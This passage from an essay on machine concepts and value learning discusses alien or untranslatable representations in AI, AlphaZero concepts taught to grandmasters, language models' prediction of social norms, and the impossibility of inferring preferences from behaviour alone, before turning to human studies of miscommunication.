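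Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that a patient interpreter could always find a translation. First, the interpreter may see that the system is classifying things intelligently but find no human category that sorts them in the same way. Second, the system may lack the beliefs or desires that radical interpretation assumes. Radical interpretation means working out what a being means, believes and wants from its behaviour alone, and Cappelen and Dever thought that the AI systems they knew had nothing like desires.

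That second reason looks weaker for recent systems. Mazeika and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found that language models' choices are substantially consistent, as if the models had stable preferences. An interpreter could start from that consistency, although it doesn't show what inside the models produces the choices.

The first reason depends on what counts as a translation. There may be no English word today for the factor in the dying town, but people might learn to recognise it and name it once the system has pointed to enough examples. Physicists had no term for Einstein's concept of mass before Einstein, and now students learn it. The town's factor can't be translated into present-day English, but the story doesn't show whether it would stay untranslatable after people had tried to learn it.

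A sceptic could still ask why we should say that such a system means anything at all. Cappelen and Dever take this worry seriously and illustrate it with a man who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks mean things in their own way, through the positions of their quartz crystals. His claim is absurd because his theory doesn't help us explain anything. By contrast, we might interpret the outputs of an AI that guides the economy as sets of probabilities over strategies in a game. That interpretation could help us explain how the system responds to markets and judge how well it does its job. If so, we would have a reason to call its states meaningful without being able to translate them, which is the kind of reason Davidson said we would lack.

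### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever think some communication would be possible despite alien content. One remedy, which they call *bridging*, is to find human content that corresponds to the alien content without being identical to it.

When no human sentence expresses a machine's content exactly, one with a similar content will sometimes do. In other cases, the human content is part of the machine's, as a description in words captures part of what a painting shows. More difficult cases require a rule for matching one to the other. For example, "ouch" doesn't state a fact, so no factual statement has exactly the same meaning, but "I am in pain" corresponds to it well enough for most purposes. To find such rules for a machine, we would have to know what its contents do for it, and Cappelen and Dever admit that our ideas about what contents are for come almost entirely from human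 beings.

The other remedy is *integration*, which means acquiring the alien content ourselves. Introducing a word, such as "gloobish", for whatever the system detects when its red light flashes teaches us nothing if the word is only shorthand for "whatever makes the red light flash". Someone who knows no Greek can likewise use a word for whatever a line of Homer means and still not understand the line.

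We want "gloobish" to mean the property itself. People can do this with words by relying on each other. Putnam could use "elm" to mean elms because other people could tell elms from beeches. Cappelen and Dever wonder whether we can rely on a machine in the same way, since deferring to somebody may involve respecting them and thinking they know more. If the machine's words get their meaning from causal contact with things and with other users, perhaps we only need to interact with it for long enough. If their meaning depends on conventions of trust and truthfulness that the machine can't take part in, integration with it may be impossible.

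Suppose the widow's robot sorts cups by how quickly the warmth of a hand fades from them, which helps it predict which ones she will want again. She could approximate this category as "cups I've just been holding", but that leaves out the rate of cooling. To learn the robot's category, she would have to practise with its heat camera until she could sort new cups as it does.

### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

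Cappelen and Dever's examples are imaginary, but Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for real ones. They use the term *xeno-representation* for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept for.

Their proposal depends on separating two achievements. Researchers *designate* a representation when they can say where in the network it is, measure when it is active and change it. They *interpret* it when they can say what it is about. Designation doesn't require interpretation. To show that an internal state Z affects some behaviour Y, for example, it is enough to change the state and find that

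P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

where "do" means that the researchers set the state themselves instead of waiting for it to occur, and δ is the size of the change. They also need to make random changes of the same size, in case any disturbance at all would have had the same effect.

Suppose engineers find a pattern of activity in the widow's robot that, when strengthened, makes the robot leave objects alone. They could study the pattern for months, list every object that triggers it and still not know what those objects have in common. If independent methods kept finding the same pattern while every attempt to label it failed, Pierucci and colleagues would count it as a candidate for a concept that no human language can translate.

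They also give a mathematical argument that there is a great deal to look for. Let 𝒵 be the set of all the internal states that a network could be in. A property, in the broadest sense, is any way of dividing those states into two groups, so there is one property for every subset of 𝒵. If 𝒵 is infinite, a theorem by Georg Cantor shows that it has more subsets than members:

|P(𝒵)| > |𝒵|

where P(𝒵) is the set of all those subsets. It follows that the properties can't be put in a numbered list. Finite descriptions can, since we can arrange them by length and then alphabetically. So there are more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no finite description at all.

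The mathematics is correct, but we can learn very little from it about trained models. Most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that no network uses. There are likewise more sets of whole numbers than there are finite descriptions, but this does not imply that people who work with numbers use indescribable sets. Pierucci and colleagues concede that which properties trained models use is an empirical question.

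Real networks also have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Ten units that each hold a 16-bit number can be in 2¹⁶⁰ states. In principle, someone could describe any property of these states by listing the ones that have it, though the list might be impractically long. Pierucci and colleagues also accept this, and say the gap in real networks is one of complexity.

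A further problem, which seems more serious, is that a trained network draws all its distinctions with a finite set of weights. Those weights, with a note of where to look, are already a finite description of any distinction the network uses. If researchers have a repeatable procedure for locating a representation, they can also write that procedure down. Any xeno-representation they managed to designate would therefore have a finite description. It would lack a description that people could *understand*, but Cantor's theorem does not concern understanding.

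Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, that most methods of searching a network for concepts will mostly find familiar ones, even if it also contains others. These methods start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for it in the network. One common method trains a small program to detect the concept from the network's activity, which requires examples that people have already labelled.

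Some robot sensors divide up the world differently from human noses and skin. An electronic nose registers a smell as the changing responses of several gas sensors at once, and some touch sensors record contact as pictures of a surface being deformed. A network trained on readings from these devices might learn stable and useful distinctions that we have no words for.

Pierucci and colleagues don't report finding a xeno-representation, and their examples are hypothetical. In one, steering a model from its representation of love towards its representation of Gödel's theorem changes the model's writing in regular ways that nobody can summarise. In another, a feature makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to describe. They also expect language models' concepts to overlap largely with human ones, because people wrote most of the training text.

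In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider a stronger possibility, that machines could have "alien concepts" that people would be unable to understand even with effort and good explanations. If a model relied heavily on these concepts, it might be impossible to explain its workings to people. They call the opposite conjecture *explanatory optimism*. Its weak form holds that people could understand most of a model's important behaviour, given enough time and the right tools. They acknowledge that they offer no argument for it.

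### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar machine concept comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts could be recovered from its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the same program for concepts that people lacked.

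They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal space, represented by a vector v. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered, and looked for the simplest v satisfying

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the network's internal state t moves into the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ is its state at the same point in a worse one. ("Simplest" meant the smallest total when they added up the sizes of the numbers in v.) A vector like this stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternatives don't. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Nobody had to say in advance what the something was.

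This produced many vectors, including some for familiar ideas and some that applied to a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and it improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

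They then checked whether the remaining concepts were new, using the score

N(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The vectors hᵢ come from the network's internal states when it processes grandmasters' games, and the aᵢ from its states when it processes its own games. Each half of the formula measures how much of v is left over after approximating it as closely as possible with one of these sets of vectors. A positive score means that the vectors from AlphaZero's games approximate the concept better than those from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive regardless of how many vectors they allowed, which removed another 27.1%.

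Finally, they tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
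| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Together, they went from solving 25% of the puzzles to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero's plan also took the bishop there, but first used it to provoke Black into advancing a pawn. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight. Because the pawn had advanced, Black's king was exposed and White stood better. Without the bishop's detour, White would have been losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four afterwards.

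The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. All four players went through the same stages, with no comparison group, so it is unclear how much they would have improved by studying other AlphaZero games. Some of their improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. The researchers thought this less likely for professional players, who already look for such moves, but couldn't rule it out. Answers were marked correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the machine.

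Even so, the grandmasters seem to have learned something that nobody could put into words. Schut and colleagues described the concept behind the bishop puzzle only loosely, as exploiting weaknesses and improving the position of one's pieces, and admitted that it wasn't obvious what united their examples. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, they had designated the concept without fully interpreting it, and a person still got better at using it. This is fairly close to what Cappelen and Dever mean by integration.

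The researchers deliberately selected concepts that they could teach to another program, so the result doesn't establish explanatory optimism. They can't say how many important concepts people could never learn. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because grandmasters have the same information about the board as AlphaZero, the same rules and the same goal. A robot's owner doesn't share its sensors and may not know its goal.

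### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, and her colleagues John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that human words developed to meet human needs and are unlikely to fit a machine's concepts neatly. They recommended inventing new words, both for machine concepts that people want to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to convey something precise.

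They showed how to add such a word to a language model, using words that control how long the model's answers are and how much they vary. Developers give the model one new vocabulary item and adjust only that item's vector until using the word in a request has the intended effect.

Length and variety are ordinary human concepts, though, so this showed people teaching a machine. Teaching a machine's concept to people is harder, because nobody can adjust a single vector in a person's head. The chess study suggests using examples instead. For a robot's heat or gas readings, people would first need the examples converted into a form they can sense, and the conversion might remove the distinction that the word was meant to express.

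### Minds too strange to recognise

Schut and colleagues already knew that AlphaZero was good at chess, so they had a reason to look for concepts inside it. If a machine's behaviour made no sense to anyone, people might never look.

The roboticist Murray Shanahan discussed this possibility in his essay *Conscious Exotica* (2016). He borrowed the idea of a "space of possible minds" from the philosopher Aaron Sloman and charted it on two axes, how humanlike a thing's behaviour is and its capacity for consciousness. People score highly on both, and a brick scores zero on both. A machine that behaved just like a person but felt nothing would score highly only on the first. Shanahan used "conscious exotica" for beings that are conscious but behave very differently from us.

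We might come to recognise some of these beings. Scientists could work out what the being responds to, find purposes in behaviour that had looked random, and perhaps devise a way to interact with it. But Shanahan also considered things that would remain inscrutable however long anyone studied them. Following Wittgenstein, he would not say that such a thing might have an inner life that nobody could ever detect. Nagel would probably allow that it might, since he thought there can be facts we are unable to find out.

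They can agree that there might be a being that people could come to understand but never think to study. Suppose a machine expressed itself by slowly warming and cooling its casing in patterns that took several days to complete. An engineer who noticed would probably assume the thermostat was faulty and replace it.

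## Could such a robot learn human values and culture?

A robot could share nearly all of its owner's concepts and still not know what she values. Suppose the widow has her sister to dinner, and the robot has to decide whether to clear the table while the sister is still eating. It might correctly predict that most people would call this rude. It might also understand that slow eaters feel hurried when someone starts clearing plates. And it might care whether the sister feels hurried. People usually do all three together, so it is easy to assume that a robot that does one also does the others.

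A robot that only predicts may leave the plates but still start a noisy dishwasher beside the guest, much as the coat robot would have packed the pipe. A robot that understands the reason doesn't necessarily care about her, just as a con artist can understand his victims without caring about them.

Some people seem to judge right and wrong without caring much about either. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites evidence that people with psychopathic traits can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment in which participants sorted misdeeds into moral wrongs and breaches of convention, knowing that half belonged in each group. Overall psychopathy didn't predict worse performance. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in answers, perhaps because intelligent people can pick up patterns in how others use moral language. However,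 participants with the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse, and *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy affected judgements about causing distress. People who don't care about right and wrong may therefore fail to predict some of the moral judgements that others make.

### Predicting American manners

Language models predict everyday manners very well, at least for the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate it is to do 37 things in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 to 9. The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating for each combination.

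GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were closer to those averages than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 98% of participants. But the comparison favours the models because they were estimating an average, while the people were giving their own opinions. Someone who likes whistling on buses, and knows that most people don't, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues accept that predicting a consensus is different from having a humanlike understanding of it.

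People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. The participants were probably thinking of hymn books and prayers, whereas the model's estimate may have reflected someone reading a novel. All four models also rated mumbling at the cinema much lower than people did, apparently without accounting for it being the considerate way to talk there. When one model's rating was too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, so checking with a second model would often fail to expose the mistake.

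### Whose manners?

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on norms in 90 societies. The models had to estimate each society's average ratings of 15 behaviours in 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers compared these estimates with survey ratings from 25,422 people.

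The models underestimated how much societies differ. On average, the differences they predicted were only 43% to 49% as large as those in the survey. Within each society, however, they spread their ratings more widely than people did, so they didn't compress ratings in general. They were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behaviour in a given situation. For each combination of behaviour and situation, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey across societies, and these correlations averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over behaviour that some find vulgar.

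Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models detected the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. Yet these answers were not especially close to Americans' actual survey responses, and by that measure the United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90. The models seem to default to a slightly inaccurate idea of the United States.

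The survey samples were not representative, and students made up 70% of each on average. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its match with the student answers. The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, though most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied.

Language models are similarly uneven on moral questions. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions often matched international survey answers better, but could still fail on particular regions or contentious issues. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models tended to permit acts in dilemmas framed around care and fairness, and to forbid them in dilemmas framed around loyalty, authority or sanctity.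 They showed this pattern in English, Russian and Chinese, although the human cultures differ.

Models may also underestimate how much people in one society differ. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' and people's answers about how people react when somebody breaks a social norm, and found that the models' answers varied less. The models also expected more punishment and interference, where people preferred restraint. A robot with this bias might tell off a visiting child because it wrongly believed the widow would want it to.

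So far, the models best match the average opinion of an American sample. They fail to capture much of how opinion in other societies differs from that average, and they probably also fail to capture the views of unusual people in any society. The widow's robot has to deal with one person, who may not be average in the ways that matter to her.

### Manners in a room

A robot also has to recognise which norm applies in a given scene. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this with 1,853 questions about videos that people filmed from their own point of view. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the wish to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions, and then the best justification for it.

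The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Two people had checked every answer, and the researchers settled disagreements, so the high human score partly reflects how they built the test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Better senses would not have fixed most of the models' errors. EgoNormia examined their reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed more than 70% of errors to mistakes about norms and less than 25% to perception. Some models failed to recognise which actions were sensible, while others recognised the relevant norms but prioritised the wrong one. Seeing the scene still helped, as GPT-4o scored 39.8% with the video and 21.0% with only another model's description. A robot whose heat or radar readings reach its language model as a short caption might have the same problem, but EgoNormia used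 ordinary video and didn't test this.

### Why watching is not enough

These tests are mostly about what people would approve of, but to help someone in a new situation, a robot needs to know what she wants. It might try to work this out by watching her. In one version of this approach, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, the robot looks for a reward function that would explain her behaviour. The function gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it.

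People are forgetful and biased, so wants alone don't determine what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore described a person with two parts. R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which covers everything that turns her wants into actions, mistakes included. Together they produce her policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

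p(R) = π

Behaviour reveals only π, and many pairs of p and R produce the same π. Suppose the widow opens her bedroom window on dry nights and shuts it on wet ones. The table gives three explanations, each with the value she puts on an open window and on a shut one.

| The widow is | Dry night (open, shut) | Wet night (open, shut) | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Takes the higher value |
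| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | Takes the lower value |
| A creature of habit, with reward 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Opens it if dry and shuts it if wet, whatever the values |

All three widows do the same thing every night, but they need different help. A robot should open the window on dry nights for the rational widow, and on rainy nights for the anti-rational one, who wants the rain in and the fresh air out. The widow with the habit doesn't mind whether the window is open or closed.

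Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows her whole policy. Nor does the problem depend on windows. If −p is the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

so every explanation of a person's behaviour has a twin in which she wants the reverse. Another explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else. On that account she never makes a mistake, and if she traps her finger in the window, she wanted to.

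An obvious response is that these explanations are silly and the robot should choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't choose the right one. They measured the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any explanation, a few more lines of code can work out what it would make her do, store that as a habit and set all her wants to zero. This means that

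K(habit, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair that fits her behaviour, where c is the length of the extra code. No explanation can be much simpler than the one in which she wants nothing. Reversing the signs is also cheap, so the widow who hates fresh air is about as simple as the one who loves it.

The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify all her biases. This is doubtful, because if her behaviour really does come from wants that she pursues imperfectly, the shortest description of it might have to include those wants. Even then, the realistic explanation would only be as simple as its reversed version.

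Opposite desires can also explain the same act by a sensible person. In another of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Seeing her reasoning would reveal which she wants, but only to someone who knew what each part of it stood for, which is the symbol grounding problem again.

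### Asking her, and reading about people

The widow can tell the robot that she likes fresh air, but talking is also behaviour. Her policy includes everything she would say, and the anti-rational widow would say the same words. What she says helps only if the robot assumes that people generally mean what they say, much as Davidson's interpreter has to assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. With that assumption, one sentence from her is enough to rule out the other two explanations.

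Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that the task was hopeless. People work out each other's wants all the time and often agree on what someone wants, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann called these *normative assumptions*. Developers could build some into a robot, such as the assumption that people usually try to get what they want but tend to be impatient.

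A language model may make most of that work unnecessary. It has learned from many accounts of people wanting things, making mistakes and regretting them, in which people trap their fingers in windows only by accident. Developers could have the robot treat people's ordinary explanations of one another as roughly right, which is probably the best practical reply to the theorem. No observation can justify this assumption either, but people rely on it too, so it isn't a special weakness of robots.

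People explain behaviour differently, which makes it difficult for a robot to borrow human assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and evidence that people describe even their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. The robot would therefore have to borrow the assumptions of particular people. If it relies on a language model's defaults, its assumptions may come from how that model represents America.

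### Learning "cruel" from outside

A more radical objection is that a robot could hear every explanation and still be unable to apply it, because it doesn't live as people do. The argument starts with Wittgenstein, who imagined in *Philosophical Investigations* a pupil who learns to keep adding two, reaches 1,000, and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, thinking he is going on in the same way. We can give him more examples, but he could misread those too. Wittgenstein thought that rules work because people already share reactions and activities, which he called a form of life.

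The philosopher John McDowell applied this to value words in 1981. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that McDowell's opponents believed a concept such as "cruel" can be split into a factual description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. McDowell argued that if they were right, an outsider could learn the factual part alone and predict which new acts people would call cruel, without seeing the point of condemning them. He thought no outsider could do this, and concluded that the two parts can't be separated.

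It seems hard to say what all cruel acts have in common without relying on our understanding of cruelty. A dentist knowingly hurts people without being cruel, and someone can be very cruel by saying nothing. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that philosophers who think such concepts can't be split into factual and evaluative parts must hold that the things they apply to share no factual pattern. She argues that this also commits them to a radical holism, on which the importance of any feature depends on the rest of the case, and to doubting that general principles could capture morality.

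The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes ways to resist McDowell's argument. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed that "courageous" means, roughly, that an act is good because the person risks harm for something worth more than that harm. On their account, the factual and evaluative parts are distinct, but an outsider still has to find out what people consider worth the risk. There might also be a factual pattern behind "cruel" that nobody could discover by thinking about the word, just as nobody could discover that water is H₂O by thinking about the word "water". A network trained on millions of uses of "cruel" might have learned that pattern, even if its developers couldn't state it.

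The strongest reply is that people learn the values of ways of life they have never shared. A historian can learn which insults a duellist would have thought dishonourable without wanting to duel. McDowell's outsider can't enter into the outlook even in imagination, but reading may be enough to let a robot do so.

Language models give this reply some support. They have never been to a party or a funeral, but they predict very accurately how appropriate Americans will rate a behaviour. McDowell could answer that the models learned from insiders' writing and picked up their outlook along with the facts. That may be right, but then a robot can learn an outlook by reading. Still, the models' mistake about what people do with books in church is the sort an outsider would make. "Appropriate" is also much vaguer than "cruel", so these ratings test his argument only indirectly.

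### A body with something to lose

Unlike the historian, the widow's robot has never been afraid or wanted respect, and it may have no stake in how things turn out. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, noted that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and asked whose goals these are. A tidying robot gets its goals from its makers and its owner, whereas a living thing has to keep itself alive. That depends on homeostasis, the regulation of temperature, blood sugar and other bodily states within survivable limits. Man and Damasio described feelings as the mental expression of how well this regulation is going.

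On this view, values begin with a vulnerable body. Things can go well or badly for a creature that has to keep itself alive, so some things matter to it, and it can come to care about others. An ordinary robot can break, but the damage doesn't matter to it, so it can only serve someone else's values. Drawing on progress with soft materials, Man and Damasio proposed robots that regulate their own condition. They thought that, under certain conditions, such machines might acquire something like feelings. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot would need to understand its internal state to notice threats to it.

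Even if they are right, a vulnerable body gives a robot a reason to look after itself, which is different from caring about people. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested this with simulated agents that had to keep their own internal states within limits. Directly observing a partner's internal state did not by itself lead agents to help. They helped when the partner's state also changed their own. They could also learn to help by getting better at reading a partner's state from its outward expressions.

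This is the strongest reply to the argument from vulnerability, because every agent had needs of its own and the link to the partner made the difference. The simulation doesn't show whether the link would work for a machine without needs, though an engineer could presumably reward a robot for its owner's wellbeing and leave out its own. Whether that robot would really care, or only behave as if it did, is a question about its inner life. A robot also wouldn't learn much about human needs from its own. It might have to avoid overheating or running out of charge, but these needs have little to do with bereavement or growing old.

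Linking a robot to its owner's feelings also doesn't make it understand her reasons. Suppose engineers designed the widow's robot to respond to signs of her distress, such as changes in her breathing, as it would to damage to its own body. It would try hard to prevent them. If she cried whenever she looked at photographs of her husband, it might put the photographs away.

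## Why do people miss misunderstandings among themselves?

The widow might assume her robot had moved the missing photographs while tidying, and never learn that it had misunderstood why she cried. People miss misunderstandings with each other too, even though they have similar bodies, mostly the same senses and often the same language. Psychologists have measured how often this happens, and some of the causes they suggest could also apply when one party is a machine.

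### The illusion of understanding

Speakers find it hard to say "Angela shot the man with the gun" in a way that tells a listener who had the gun. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) gave 40 pairs of people this kind of task. One person in each pair read out 12 sentences with ambiguous grammar and four with an ambiguous word, such as "letter" in "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses". The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous and judged whether the listener had understood each one.

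*Illusion of Transparency* reports that speakers believed listeners had understood 72% of the sentences, when they had understood only 61%. Speakers thought they had been understood in 46% of the cases where the listener misunderstood, but thought they had been misunderstood in only 12% of the cases where the listener understood. (The university's news report, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, describes the 46% differently, but only this reading fits the other figures: 0.61 × 0.88 + 0.39 × 0.46 ≈ 0.72.) Listeners were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

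The *illusion of understanding* is the tendency to overestimate how well one has understood others or been understood by them. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau, Geipel and colleagues (2022) tested whether it occurs even when people share no language. They first had 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers sit back to back. One person in each pair said a phrase such as "What have you been up to?" and tried to convey one of four meanings, for example suspicion of an affair or anger that the other person was half an hour late. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but thought they were right 85% of the time. Speakers thought the listeners were right 70% of the time.

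The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. The Americans were right 35% of the time and thought they were right 65% of the time. The Chinese speakers knew that these listeners wouldn't understand the words, but still expected them to succeed half the time. This is a little less strange given that the Americans had English translations of the phrases and of the four meanings, so they only had to interpret the tone of voice.

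Knowing part of a language may make the illusion worse. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) describes a similar test. People heard phrases in Spanish, which is related to Italian, or in a dialect from northern Jiangsu in China, which is related to Mandarin. They had never learned either, and everyone saw a translation first. Native Spanish speakers also listened to the Spanish recordings for comparison.

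| Listeners | Heard | Were right | Thought they were right | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Jiangsu dialect | 26% | 54% | 28 |
| Italian | Spanish | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 42% | 89% | 48 |
| Mandarin-speaking | Spanish | 32% | 77% | 45 |
| Mandarin-speaking | Jiangsu dialect | 30% | 83% | 53 |

The Mandarin speakers were no better at interpreting the dialect than the Spanish, but familiar-sounding words made them more confident. In both groups, the difference in confidence statistically accounted for the difference in overestimation. This is hardly surprising, since being confident in an answer is nearly the same as believing it is right.

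Familiarity with a person seems to have a similar effect. According to UChicago News' *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds*, speakers in another experiment were more confident of being understood by their spouse than by a stranger. The same researchers found that students overestimated how well they communicated with their friends.

The percentages in Lau's and Ren's studies probably exaggerate the illusion, because participants answered only yes or no when asked whether a choice was right. Someone who feels 55% sure of each of 12 answers will say yes 12 times, and the researchers will record a belief in 100% success, although the person expects to get six or seven right. The Italians who heard Spanish rated their confidence at 4.65 out of 7 on average, not far above the middle of the scale.

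People can miss misunderstandings when their confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In Lau and colleagues' study, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.17 for Chinese listeners and 0.23 for speakers. Speaker and listener both thought they had succeeded 61% of the time. They were wrong in 48% of those cases, and neither would have had any reason to check.

### Crossed conversations

Those listeners couldn't ask questions. In a real conversation, one might expect the next few messages to expose any serious confusion. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) asked 20 students and professors whether a person would notice if their conversation partner suddenly started talking as if to someone else, and all 20 thought so.

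The researchers tested this with 40 students, who chatted in pairs by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Some pairs had to find differences in colour between their two copies. Others discussed which of the five they would most and least like to spend a day with. Four times, the software secretly connected each student for 30 seconds to a member of another pair, who was discussing a different cartoon of different people. At the end, the researchers told the students that this had happened to half of all participants, and offered them $3 for correctly saying whether it had happened to them.

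Galantucci and Roberts found that 13 of 34 students (38%) whose conversations had been crossed said that they had not been. The count leaves out six other students whose answer contradicted everything else they had reported about the chat. Most of the 13 had received at least one glaring clue, such as a remark about a celebrity who wasn't in their cartoon. Judges who later read the transcripts, knowing what to look for, misclassified only five of the 40 crossed ones.

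The true rate of noticing may be lower still, because some students who said "crossed" were presumably guessing. When the researchers ran the experiment without any crossings, six of 20 new participants said the same. Among all 40 students in the crossed chats, 26 said it, or 65%. If d is the share who really noticed, and the rest said "crossed" as often as people in the uncrossed chats, then

0.65 = d + (1 − d) × 0.30

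which gives d = 0.5. With so few people this is only a rough estimate, but perhaps half of them missed something that outsiders could see easily.

### Different concepts of a penguin

Two people who stay on the same subject can still attach different concepts to the same word. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each participant compared 36 pairs of animals with one target animal, or 36 pairs of politicians with one target politician. Participants answered each question twice, and their two answers matched 88% of the time, so they were not choosing at random.

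The researchers then sorted people into groups with similar answers. Their statistical method kept the number of groups small, adding another only when people differed by more than their own inconsistency could explain. They estimated that the population holds at least ten to thirty versions of each common concept. The chance that two people picked at random had the same version was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

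Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They tended to say about two thirds, almost regardless of how many actually agreed. Even when hardly anyone shared their answer, people usually thought they were in the majority.

"Concept" has a limited meaning here. One person may compare animals by size and another by where they live, yet both can recognise a penguin. However, Marti and colleagues found similar numbers of groups when they asked another 1,000 people which adjectives applied to each animal or politician. People agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether they are graceful. Their concepts overlapped on the points most likely to come up, much as the widow and her robot agreed about the kettle.

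### Hidden differences in colour and imagery

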